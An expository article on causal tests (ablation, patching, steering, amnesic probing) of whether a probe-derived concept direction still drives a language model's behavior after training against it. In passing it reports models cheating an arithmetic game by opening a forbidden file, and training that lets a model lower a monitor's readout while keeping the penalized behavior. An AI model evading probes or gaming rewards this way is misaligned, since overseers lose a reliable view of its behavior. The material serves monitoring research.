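# Causal intervention tests of whether a concept direction still drives behavior after training

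## Concept directions, rewards built on them, and the question asked after training

A language model computes its next word using long lists of numbers, and researchers can often tell from those numbers whether the text has some property, such as whether a statement is true or a reply is toxic. Over the past few years, they have also begun to use these readings in training to reward honest answers or penalize toxic ones. A reading can stay accurate throughout training but lose its connection to what the model does, and checking its accuracy will not reveal this. Researchers therefore use causal intervention tests, in which they change the numbers while the model runs, only in the respect that corresponds to the concept, and record whether the model's behavior changes too.

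### Reading a concept from an activation

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model computes a vector of numbers called the activation, h. In the model used in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), h has 2,304 entries.

Layers do not overwrite one another. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write in essence as

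h (this layer) = h (layer below) + attention output + MLP output.

Attention carries information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Because the residual stream is a sum, what an early layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it, even if no later layer uses it. This is one reason a concept can be present in an activation but irrelevant to the output.

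To find a concept in h, a researcher collects examples with and without it and trains a small classifier, a probe, on their activations. A linear probe weights the entries of h and adds them up. Its weights, scaled to length one, form a concept direction w, and the dot product w·h is the readout. There is also a recipe that needs no classifier at all: average the activations of each group, subtract, and scale the result to length one. This is the difference of means,

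w = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖.

Take a toy model whose activations have two entries. True statements average (4, 5) and false ones (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and so w = (0.6, 0.8). A new statement with activation h = (3, 3) has the readout

w·h = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2.

The new statement's readout of 4.2 is just above 3.9, the midpoint between the two group averages' readouts of 6.4 and 1.4, so a classifier that cuts at the midpoint would count the statement as true. An activation of (5, 1.5) also gives 4.2, because the readout reduces the whole vector to one number and discards the rest of the information.

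A difference of means and a probe can yield quite different directions from the same data. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) explains that the difference of means follows how activations move when the concept changes, provided nothing else changes along with it, while a probe's direction can tilt away from that line when doing so improves classification. The choice matters a good deal for causal tests. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built both kinds of truth direction in LLaMA-2-13B from the same statements about cities, then shifted activations along each one to make the model treat false statements as true. They scored each shift by how much of the gap in the model's TRUE-versus-FALSE probabilities it covered. The probe's direction (from logistic regression) covered 0.13 of the gap, and the difference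 of means covered 0.77. When they shifted activations to make the model treat true statements as false, the probe's direction covered 0.19 and the difference of means 0.90.

That advantage has held up reasonably well. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) found the same ordering with a different intervention, and a rerun of one of the difference-of-means results with the software package *MURANO* (2026) gave 0.88 and 0.98, where Marks and Tegmark had 0.85 and 0.97. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, however, the two city directions were nearly equally effective at turning false into true, at 0.55 and 0.58.

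### What AUC measures

Researchers usually grade a readout by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three true statements have readouts of 6.1, 4.2 and 3.5, and two false ones have 3.9 and 1.0. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A readout with no relation to the concept has an AUC of 0.5, and one with an AUC below 0.5 tends to score negative examples above positive ones. After one long training run, Fel and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.30 for a harmfulness probe, so a harmful answer outscored a safe one in only three pairs out of ten.

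The AUC is calculated only from the readouts and the labels. On a fixed set of texts, activations at layer 19 depend only on the first nineteen layers. Filling every later layer with random weights would turn the model's output to gibberish but leave the AUC at layer 19 unchanged. The AUC therefore measures the association between readouts and labels and cannot show whether the later layers use the direction.

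More than one direction can reach a high AUC. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger switches them to a hidden policy. The detector's direction came from pairs of short exchanges in which a question about doing something dangerous was answered "yes" or "no". The exchanges could be unrelated to the hidden behavior, and the detector still reached an AUC above 0.99. The proposed explanation is that triggered and ordinary activations lie so far apart that many directions separate them. Presumably few of those directions affect the model's output.

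### Four ways a readout enters training

A rewarded direction is one whose readout is used as a reward, penalty or label. Developers have done this in at least four ways, which differ in how directly training can act on the activations that produce the readout.

The loosest way to tie training to a probe is to use the probe only once, before training starts. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had the small model Gemma-3-1B write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. They scored the replies with a toxicity probe on the original model's activations, then labeled the lowest-scoring reply as preferred and the highest-scoring one as rejected. Training then raised the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones, without using the probe again. The share of toxic replies fell from 0.23 to 0.14, and the same probe still had an AUC of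 0.977 on the trained model. This was a single run, and Wehner and Fritz call their results noisy.

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every new text the model writes. A developer can get one by passing the text through a frozen copy of the original model and reading the copy's activations. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this to reduce invented facts, a method they call reinforcement learning from feature rewards. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) used a frozen copy to discourage padding, the reasoning steps a model adds after its answer is already recoverable from what it has written. Texts with too high a padding score earned no reward. On freshly labeled programming solutions, their probe had an AUC of 1.000, the maximum, before, during and after training. This result does not show whether the direction the probe reads still influenced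 the model's behavior.

The score can also be computed from the activations of the model being trained and used as a plain number. Fel and colleagues compared this with a frozen scorer on an arithmetic game that Qwen3.5-9B could win by opening a forbidden file. When they subtracted the score from the reward, the cheating nearly vanished in both cases.

Finally, a developer can include the readout in the training loss and let the gradient, which determines the direction each weight moves, pass back through the activations. Wehner and Fritz added the toxicity probe's output to the ordinary loss for predicting text. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, applied a penalty of max(0, 1 + z) to each token, where z is the probe's score. The penalty is zero only when z is −1 or lower.

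A formula from Fel and colleagues separates these cases. Write r for the readout of a text, used directly as a cost, and π(text) for the probability that the model with weights θ produces that text. The gradient of the average cost has two parts:

∇θ E[r] = E[ r · ∇θ log π(text) ] + E[ ∇θ r ].

The log π term changes which texts the model is likely to write, while the ∇θ r term changes the readout for a fixed text. If the readout comes from a frozen copy, r does not depend on the trained weights, so ∇θ r is zero. If it comes from the model being trained but is treated as a constant, the developer leaves the ∇θ r term out of the update, though the readout can still drift as the weights change for other reasons. Only the penalty with a gradient keeps both terms, so it is the only case in which training pushes directly on h.

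In the arithmetic game, the original probe's balanced accuracy (its accuracy averaged over the two classes) fell from 0.98 to 0.57 after 150 updates when the gradient passed through the score, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 in the other two arrangements. A newly trained probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 in all three. Libon and colleagues also found that harmfulness and dishonesty were still linearly readable after training. The concept tends to stay in the activations even when the old direction no longer detects it well.

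However, none of the four objectives contains a term for what the later layers do with the component of h along w. A model that writes fewer toxic replies because its later layers respond to that component gets the same reward as one that produces the same replies through some other mechanism, so which of the two a training run produces has to be tested.

### Tracking, predicting and driving

After training, the readout may still follow the concept, but does changing the readout still change behavior? Claims about concept directions often conflate three properties that need separate evidence.

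When a model judges statements true or false, the readout *tracks the concept* if it is higher on true statements than on false ones. It *predicts the behavior* if it is higher on statements the model calls true than on those it calls false. The readout may track the concept without predicting the behavior if the model gives in to users who insist on the wrong answer. An AUC can measure either property, using the facts as labels for the first and the model's answers as labels for the second.

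The readout *drives the behavior* if raising it, while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, makes the model more likely to answer "true". Neither AUC can establish this, because an earlier layer may write the same information along two directions, and both will predict the answers equally well even if later layers use only one. A direction's causal role is the extent to which changing the activation along it changes behavior as the concept predicts. An intervention that only garbles the output changes behavior, but not in the predicted way. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) makes the general point that a probe shows that a variable is readable from a layer, but only an intervention can show that the model uses it.

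Even without any special training, it is easy to find directions that let a probe detect a concept but don't drive the model's behavior. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke activations down into learned features and compared the features used only by the probe with those used by both the probe and the model. Removing shared features flipped the model's output far more often than removing equally many probe-only or random ones. Removing probe-only features changed the probe's readout but not the model's behavior. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large effect on later layers. This lowered median accuracy from 93.8% to 90.4% but made the directions substantially better at changing the output, so the best direction for detecting a concept was evidently not the best one for influencing behavior.

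In a further experiment, Fel and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell land birds from water birds on pictures where the background always matched the bird, and penalized the output's sensitivity to the background direction. Accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background rose from 51.6% to at least 93%. Under some versions of the penalty, the original direction still predicted the background with an AUC near 1.0. So after training, a direction can still predict a concept almost perfectly even though the network's output has largely stopped depending on that concept. Fel and colleagues intended this effect, but if training with a reward for truthfulness produced it, it would be an accident that an AUC would not reveal.

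### Why the tests begin before training

Three interventions can detect such a loss. Ablation removes the activation's component along the direction while the model runs, and a change in behavior suggests that the model was using that component. Patching replaces the component on one input with its value from a second input, to see whether the output moves toward the model's output on the second input. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation and measures how behavior changes as the multiple grows.

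Each of these tests yields a number for the trained model, but that number alone cannot show that the direction lost influence during training. Many accurate directions never had any influence, so ablating them would have had no effect even before training. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) studied 25 prompts on which Minerva-7B suppressed the true answer. Ablating the direction of a probe with 0.77 accuracy restored the true answer on none of them, whereas ablating a direction tied to the false answer restored it on 11. If someone had used the probe's direction as a reward and run the ablation only after training, it would have looked as if training had removed the direction's influence.

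Patching also needs a baseline because the size of the exchange depends on the inputs. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) moved the component along a candidate birth-year direction from a prompt about one person to a prompt about another, and checked whether the predicted decade moved toward the first person's. If training draws the two prompts' readouts closer together, the same swap transfers less, so the output shifts less even if the later layers respond to the direction as before. The researcher therefore has to record both the behavioral effect and the distance between the readouts on the original model.

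Steering tests need to report the effect at each dose, because a dose that changes nothing may be too small for that model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found no orderly response when steering along a truth direction with a perfect readout, at doses of up to 8.6% of the typical activation's length. This result is hard to interpret without knowing what the same doses did before training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) made a useful comparison by applying one refusal vector, computed before preference training, at several strengths to models trained under different protocols. The vector had less effect on models whose training had involved steering, and some of the decline remained when the vector was computed from the trained model instead.

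## How a readout can keep its correlations and lose its causal role

When an activation holds the same information along two directions, training may make the model switch from using one to using the other without changing its answers. A model whose activation has only two entries is enough to show why ordinary evaluation data don't reveal the switch.

### A concept written twice

Jiang describes a layer that stores a yes-or-no variable in two coordinates, and a probe that reads only the first. Setting the first coordinate to zero always disables the probe, but it disables the model only if the later computation uses that coordinate. If the model divides its reliance between the two coordinates, the loss is partial.

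Let the concept c be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let the activation be h = (c, c). The concept direction is w = (1, 0), so the readout is w·h = h₁ = c. The model answers "true" or "false", and the log-odds of "true" (the logit) are

z = 2[a·h₁ + (1 − a)·h₂].

The causal share a is the fraction of the behavior's dependence on the concept that passes through the tested direction. The answer depends only on h₁ when a = 1 and only on h₂ when a = 0, in which case the readout has no influence on it.

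On every ordinary input, both coordinates equal c, so

z = 2[a·c + (1 − a)·c] = 2c.

The a has dropped out. A logit of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88, so the model answers "true" to 88% of true statements and 12% of false ones whatever a is. With equally many true and false statements, the usual measurements come out like this:

| Causal share a | AUC of the readout for the facts | AUC of the readout for the model's answers | Change in z when h₁ alone rises by 1 |
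|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0 |

More data or a better statistic will not help, because a correlational check uses only the labels, activations and answers, and each combination of these has the same frequency for every a. The check cannot even determine the sign of h₁'s influence. With a = −0.5, the formula becomes z = −h₁ + 3h₂, which still equals 2c on every ordinary input, although raising h₁ alone now makes "true" less likely.

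This is strictly true only if the two copies agree perfectly. If each copy has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation between the readout and the logit is 1.00 at a = 1 and 0.99 at a = 0. In principle, a researcher could estimate a from the rare disagreements between the copies, but in a real model they would first have to find the second copy and any others.

A method can end up using w = (1, 0) because a rewarded direction is usually computed before training. Suppose the original activation was (c, 0) and training then wrote the second copy. The difference of means between true and false statements now points along (1, 1)/√2, and moving the activation a distance t in that direction changes z by √2·t for every value of a. The old and new directions both separate true from false statements with an AUC of 1, but at a = 0 only the new one influences the answer.

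Real models seem to have many directions that predict the same concept about equally well. *Decodability is Not Causality* trained logistic-regression truth probes on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with different amounts of regularization, which discourages large probe weights. Their training accuracy stayed between 0.980 and 1.000. But the most heavily regularized probe and the unregularized one depended on very different learned features. Of all the features in either probe's top 30, only 7% were in both. An arbitrary setting can thus determine which of many equally accurate directions a developer rewards. Jiang likewise found that a variable usually remained readable after the probe's own direction was removed.

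### Removing the influence without touching the readout

A similar loss is possible in a transformer with thousands of coordinates, and one can write down the weights that produce it. Choose a concept direction w at some layer. Then find every later matrix W that takes the residual stream as its input: the query, key and value matrices in each attention block, the input matrices of each MLP, and the final matrix that turns the activation into word probabilities. Replace each of them by

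W′ = W(I − wwᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix and wwᵀ is the matrix that keeps only the component along w. Multiplying out gives

W′h = Wh − (w·h)Ww,

which is what the old matrix would have produced if the activation had no component along w. Adding any multiple of w to the activation now makes no difference, because w has length one and so (I − wwᵀ)w = w − w = 0. The edit blinds the later layers to w.

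On a fixed set of texts, the readout, its AUC, and the accuracy of any new probe trained at that layer stay the same, but w no longer has any causal role.

Blinding by itself may well change what the model does. In the two-coordinate example it turns z into 2(1 − a)h₂, so a model that started at a = 1 would be left guessing. Suppose, however, that the activation holds a second copy of the concept along a direction u at right angles to w, with u·h = w·h on ordinary inputs. Then the edit can hand the lost dependence over to the copy:

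W″ = W(I − wwᵀ) + (Ww)uᵀ.

On ordinary inputs the two corrections cancel, so W″h = Wh, and the model's output does not change as long as the copies agree at every later layer. But W″w = 0, so in the two-coordinate example this edit reduces the causal share a to 0, whatever its starting value, without changing any answers.

It is also a small edit, in that the difference between W″ and W, (Ww)(u − w)ᵀ, is a column times a row and so has rank one. Wehner and Fritz trained their models with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and adds a low-rank matrix to them, and so did *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. A LoRA adapter could represent the handover exactly in any matrix it covers, though training won't necessarily reach those weights.

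A blinded model can still respond to w in one way, through normalization. Transformers normally rescale the activation before multiplying it by a matrix, dividing by a measure of its overall size, which includes the component along w. If that component makes up 5% of the activation's length, removing it changes the scale of everything else by about 0.1%, which hardly matters. But adding a perpendicular component half as long as the activation shrinks everything else by 11%, and adding one of equal length shrinks it by 29%. Strong steering could therefore change the output of a model that makes no other use of w. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* warns that its formula for the ablated directions in Minerva-7B ignores the final normalization, so its ablation results do not give a calibrated size for the causal effect.

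### How training could produce the loss

The only reason to make these edits by hand would be to check a test, but training on a readout could produce similar changes in several ways. The likelihood of this depends on how the readout is used: as labels assigned once, as a score from a frozen copy, as a score from the trained model treated as a plain number, or as a penalty whose gradient passes through the activations.

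**Behavior moves to a redundant copy.** No use of the readout directly rewards this move. In the two-coordinate example, the answers are the same for every a, so a reward based on them doesn't stop a from drifting. Other parts of training may then determine its value. Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the weights, is 4[a² + (1 − a)²] here, which is smallest at a = 0.5. If a model started at a = 1 and acquired a second copy, weight decay would slowly halve the original copy's causal share.

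A penalty with a gradient can push harder, because it acts on the activations and may leave one copy less reliable than the other. Suppose the later layers combine two noisy copies so as to estimate c as precisely as possible. If the noise in the copies has standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the best weighting is

a = s₂² / (s₁² + s₂²).

With a noise of 0.1 in each copy, a is 0.5. If training triples the noise in the first copy to 0.3, a falls to 0.1. The readout's AUC stays above 0.9999 because a noise of 0.3 is small compared with the gap of 2 between true and false statements. So a change in noise too small to noticeably affect the AUC could make most of the behavior depend on the other copy.

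Similar behavior can depend on different directions in models trained differently. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that removing refusal directions from the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct raised its harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76. In models that had become less harmful through training against repeatedly updated probes, the same removal changed the score by between −0.03 and +0.07. These models had started out without working refusals and had learned to be harmless in other ways. When asked how to make a bomb, one gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of replies, so it is unsurprising that removing refusal directions had little effect. The experiment did not remove the directions that the probes had used, so it does not show whether those directions drove the new behavior.

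**The readout tracks the text and not the decision.** An activation contains information about both the words so far and the next word. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* gives the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and then continues in neutral language. The model may well predict a harmless next word such as "removed" while a probe correctly detects the toxicity of the quotation.

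The same can happen with text the model has written itself. Wehner and Fritz averaged the activations over all the tokens of a reply, up to 64, before applying their toxicity probe. At most of those positions, the context already contained earlier words of the reply. A direction could score very well on these averages by reflecting those words, without having influenced which words the model chose.

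The gradient penalty acts directly on the model's recognition of toxic or false text. Every other use of the readout only makes some texts more likely than others, so the readout can lose its causal role while keeping its correlations. It may stay accurate simply because recognizing toxic or false text still helps the model predict what comes next.

**The readout moves along a path that the later layers don't use.** Here the pressure comes from the gradient penalty, which can change the readout without changing the text. In the two-coordinate example, training can raise h₁ by 1 without changing z if it also lowers h₂ by a/(1 − a). The required change in (h₁, h₂) is (1, −1) at a = 0.5 and (1, −9) at a = 0.9, and at a = 1 no such change exists. The less a direction matters to begin with, the easier it is to change its readout without affecting the text.

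If training shifts every activation by the same amount, the readouts keep their order and the AUC does not change. The shift alone does not change *a* either, so an intervention along *w* would still work. But the later layers now receive an offset that carries no information about the concept, and the rest of the training objective usually discourages unwanted changes in the output. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, for instance, includes a second term that keeps the answers to benign requests close to the original model's. Training can shift the readout and still preserve the output by making the later layers respond less to *w*, and the blinded weights are the limit of that process. Developers already know that a model can reduce a penalty on the readout without giving up the penalized behavior.

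**The later layers change how they respond.** All four uses can encourage this, because they all reward different output, and changing the layers after the probe is one way training can produce it. A model may represent a remark's toxicity as accurately as it did before training, but that representation may no longer lead to a toxic reply.

Behavior can change a lot while a concept remains almost as easy to read with a probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* raised the honesty score of Qwen3-14B from 0.47 to 0.63 by training against a linear probe, while the AUC of a newly trained dishonesty probe only fell from 0.99 to 0.98. Later layers could be responding differently, but several other explanations also fit these results.

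*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) examined where such a change takes place. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model on preferred and rejected replies, and Wehner and Fritz later used it with a probe. The study found that DPO shifted the activations of neurons throughout the model's MLP layers rather than switching off a few toxic neurons. Whether raising or lowering a neuron's activation reduced toxicity depended on what that neuron writes into the residual stream. Because the effect is so widely spread, an intervention on any one direction may affect only part of it.

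Wehner and Fritz compared two uses of a readout on the same toxicity task. After they trained the model on preference labels from a single probe, two other probes not used in training had an AUC of 0.938, and newly trained probes had 0.926. When a text classifier supplied the labels instead, the AUCs were 0.866 and 0.770. In a separate experiment, they trained the model to predict toxic comments, with or without a gradient penalty from probes. Those probes had an AUC of 0.974 without the penalty and between 0.942 and 0.958 with it.

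Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training rewards the model for keeping the features that separate good replies from bad ones, whereas a gradient through the probe lets the model alter what the probe reads. The claim about the gradient fits the mathematics. The claim about preference training is harder to accept as it stands, because the preference loss receives only pairs of texts whether a probe or a classifier is used, so the model has no more access to the probe's scores than to the classifier's. The difference could also be noise, and Wehner and Fritz did not test the probe direction's causal role.

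### The gap in models never trained on the readout

In some studies, a concept can be read from a direction that doesn't drive behavior, even though no probe-based reward was used. *Decodability is Not Causality* is the most informative of these here because it measured both how far each intervention moved the readout and how often it changed the answer.

Its subject was a truth direction at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, in a setting where the prompt told the model to answer deceptively. The direction separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features chosen from 16,384 learned directions. If feature i is active with strength fᵢ and points along dᵢ, the readout is roughly

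w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ).

They ranked the features by how closely dᵢ lines up with w, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" is to fᵢ. The top 100 of each ranking had 12 features in common, far more than the 0.61 expected by chance. But 88 of the 100 features best aligned with the probe were not among the 100 to which the output was most sensitive.

Ablating a set of features meant subtracting each fᵢdᵢ from the activation and letting the model continue. Removing features that appear in both rankings flipped between 13% of the answers (with 16 features) and 27% (with 54). Removing an equal number of features that appear only in the probe's ranking flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The readout shifted more when the probe-only features were removed (a relative shift of 0.24) than when the shared ones were (0.05). The model still answered "True"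 or "False" every time, so the flips were not a sign of general damage. The size of the change to the activation doesn't explain them either, because the 16 features best aligned with the probe accounted for 13.9% of the activation's length and the shared set for only 5.7%.

A readout can therefore move a long way with little effect on the answer, even in an unmodified model. Training with a gradient penalty could exploit this. Such a move resembles the change (1, −1) in the two-coordinate example because each feature moves the activation along w and along other directions, and the effects on the output may partly cancel.

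The contrast was smaller than in the headline numbers when the researchers ranked the features on one half of the data and ablated them on the other. The shared set then flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only set 8.5%. The researchers also selected features by how much each contributed to the readout, taking into account how strongly it fired. Sixteen features chosen this way flipped 17.6% of answers, more than the shared set of the same size. Alignment with w was therefore a poor guide to a feature's influence, but ablating the features that produced most of the readout was an effective way to change answers. These results come from one layer of one model, with one autoencoder.

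*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* reports a much cleaner separation. Its researchers traced which learned features contributed to a probe's score in Gemma-2-2B, and separately which contributed to the model's next word. They then removed features that appeared in only one of the two tracings, using 50 prompts per concept:

| Concept | Original score | Score without probe-only features | Next words changed | Score without output-only features | Next words changed |
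|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 | 0% | 101.8 | 100% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 | 0% | 28.7 | 100% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 | 0% | −20.9 | 92% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 | 25% | 41.8 | 100% |

The procedure makes a result like zero against a hundred percent likely from the start. The output-only features were selected because they supported the predicted next word in the tracing, so removing a few hundred of them should change that word. The probe-only features were selected partly because they showed no such support. The study reports no comparison with random features. A single next word is also a limited measure of behavior. In the harassment report example, the word "removed" could stay the same even if toxicity strongly influenced the rest of the text.

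Truthfulness, the concept most relevant to an honesty reward, was the exception. Removing the probe-only features changed a quarter of the next words, while removing the features common to both tracings lowered the score from 41.9 to 2.9 and changed 67% of the next words. Reading and output overlapped more for truthfulness than for any other concept tested. The same experiment on Llama-3.2-1B can't confirm this because the truth probe there was right only 55% of the time.

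Ablating a truth probe's direction in Minerva-7B restored none of 25 suppressed answers, but this result should also be interpreted cautiously. Most of the 25 prompts contained a false premise in a question about something else, such as how many inhabitants "London, capital of France" has. The probe distinguished false premises from true ones with 77% accuracy at layer 10, but *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* ablated its direction in layers 19 to 29, where its accuracy was only about 61%. The intervention changed only 3 of the 25 replies in any way, compared with 7 for a random direction.

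The test has a further problem. If the model used this direction to notice false premises, removing it should make the model worse at noticing them, so there would be no reason to expect a correction. The successful intervention instead removed the direction of the specific wrong name. The study shows that a probe for falsehood is no substitute for a direction tied to the false answer, but it is weaker evidence that the model made no use of the probe's direction.

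Sometimes the behavior hardly depends on the concept. *Representation Without Control* (2026) examined whether Gemma treats a settled gain or loss differently from one that exists only on paper, as people do when they decide how much risk to take next. The distinction could be read along a direction at layer 18, even on prompts unlike those used to find it, but steering along that direction did not reliably change the model's choices. The tested models also did not show the human pattern. In such a case there may be no second copy of the concept to look for, because the behavior shows no influence of the concept that another direction could explain.

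A direction can also affect behavior in the opposite way to the one predicted. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined a stage in the training of a small language model at which it did worse than chance on a two-way choice. The paper tested whether a direction that distinguished repeated words from unrepeated ones was causing the errors. If it was, removing it should have raised accuracy. Instead, subtracting the direction once lowered accuracy from 0.317 to 0.290, and subtracting four times as much lowered it to 0.230. This is the case where a is negative. An analyst who checked only whether the intervention changed behavior would have counted it as a success.

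### Many accurate directions do drive behavior

*Decodability is Not Causality* started from a truth direction that did influence the model's answers and examined which parts of it were responsible. These gaps therefore don't show that probes generally read information the model ignores. Removing the whole direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, compared with 0.7% for 16 random features. Removing the shared features changed 90 of 800 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", as one would expect after taking away a signal for truth.

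Other results are consistent with this. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* found that adjusting the neurons whose output lay closest to a toxicity probe's direction, without any training, could reduce toxicity more than DPO did. When Jiang erased a variable so thoroughly that new linear probes could barely find it, the models usually lost most of their ability to do the task, although one small model lost none of that ability after a complete erasure.

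The ablation test therefore needs to be run before training as well as after. Suppose ablating a rewarded truth direction flips 6% of a trained model's answers. If the same ablation flipped 18% before training, the effect has fallen by two-thirds. If it flipped 6% before training, there is no sign that training weakened the direction, and the developer was rewarding a direction that had only a weak effect on answers from the start.

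## Ablation: removing the direction

Ablating a direction takes one subtraction. At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − (w·h)w

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. Because w has length one, (w·h)w is the whole of h's component along w, so h′ has a readout of exactly zero. In the earlier toy model, w was (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (3, 3) had a readout of 4.2. Subtracting 4.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.52, 3.36) leaves (0.48, −0.36), and 0.6 × 0.48 − 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.

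After the subtraction, every input has the same readout, so later layers can't use it to tell a true statement from a false one. If the model's answers change, they depended on that component in some way, but it is harder to tell how, partly because of the value that replaces the component.

### Zero is not a neutral value

In the toy model, true statements have an average readout of 6.4 and false ones 1.4. A readout of zero is lower than both, so the ablation makes every statement look more false than a typical false statement. A common alternative sets the component to its average value m:

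h′ = h − (w·h − m)w.

With equal numbers of true and false statements, m is 3.9, so the activation (3, 3) moves by 0.3 instead of 4.2 and ends up halfway between the two groups.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put such choices on a common scale. They worked with pairs of statements that differed only in whether they were true, and described a replacement value v by its dose

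λ = 2(midpoint − v) / (partner's value − own value),

where the midpoint lies between the pair's two values. A dose of +1 changes nothing, 0 removes the difference between the partners, and −1 gives a statement its partner's value. Ahmad and colleagues applied this to single neurons, but the arithmetic works for any number, including a readout. For a true statement at 6.4 with a false partner at 1.4, zero ablation is a dose of 2 × 3.9 / (−5) = −1.56, well past a full reversal. For the false partner it is +1.56, which exaggerates the falsehood.

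Setting the component to its mean gives this pair a dose of 0, but it can give other pairs doses far from 0. If two partners have readouts of 4.5 and 4.0, replacing 4.5 with the mean of 3.9 gives a dose of −1.4, because the formula divides by a small difference. The dose therefore varies with each pair's readouts and is not set by the experimenter.

Zero ablation can distort a comparison between a model before and after training. Suppose training lowers every readout by 3.9 but does not change how the later layers respond. Zero ablation moved a true statement from +1 to −1.56 before training, and moves it from +1 to 0 afterward. Its effect would fall by about 60%, which an analyst could easily mistake for a loss of causal role. Replacing the readout with each model's own mean instead of zero avoids the problem.

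### Amnesic probing

Removing one direction may leave the concept readable along others. The method known as iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore keeps going. It fits a linear probe, projects out the probe's direction, fits a new probe to what remains, and repeats until no probe does better than guessing. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning all the directions collected, the result is

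h′ = h − QQᵀh,

which is the one-direction formula when Q has a single column.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to find out which grammatical information a language model relies on. Their model was BERT, which learned to fill in hidden words. They erased a property from its final activations and measured how often it still predicted the right word. For comparison, they removed an equal number of random directions. These are the results when BERT could see the word it had to predict, with all accuracies in percent:

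| Property | Probe accuracy (always guessing the commonest label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After random removal | After INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
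| Phrase start | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Phrase end | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Probe accuracy did not predict how much erasing a property hurt word prediction. The rank correlation between the two was close to zero, although with six properties only a very strong correlation would have stood out. Phrase boundaries are better evidence, because probes detected them accurately but erasing them slightly improved word prediction. The row for dependency labels is almost useless because BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions destroys nearly everything.

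Even when erasure does clearly more damage than random removal, the damage may not come from losing the intended property. Probes use whatever correlates with the label, and a word's position in the sentence, for instance, correlates with its grammatical function. Elazar and colleagues checked this by giving the model the correct labels as extra inputs and retraining the output layer. For coarse part of speech, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 97.3%, so the missing labels were enough to explain the damage. For dependency labels, it reached only 73.8%, which suggests that the erasure had also removed other useful information.

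They also erased properties from earlier layers and trained probes on the layers above. Probe accuracy in those later layers fell by only 6 to 13 points when they removed coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, but by 17 to 46 points when they removed it in the second half of the network. BERT had evidently recovered much of the information in the later layers, either from nonlinear traces that INLP leaves behind or from the surrounding words. With the target word hidden, the pattern reversed, and probe accuracy in later layers stayed at 33% to 42% after removal from the second layer.

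### Erasing less

INLP is imprecise because each new probe finds a slightly different direction, and INLP removes them all. Mean projection needs only one pass. For each class, it subtracts the average activation of all the other classes from the average activation of that class, then projects out the resulting directions. Despite its name, it does not set a component to its mean. For a yes-or-no concept, it removes only the difference of means.

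Removing one direction can be enough because of a theorem in *LEACE* (2023). If every class has the same average activation, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess under the losses normally used to train probes. These losses are convex, so a predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's average activation. When all the averages are the same, the predictor gives the same output at each of them, so guessing that output everywhere would do at least as well.

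LEACE, the method the paper introduces, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a yes-or-no concept, its formula reduces to

h′ = h − [s·(h − μ) / (s·δ)] δ, with s = Σ⁻¹δ,

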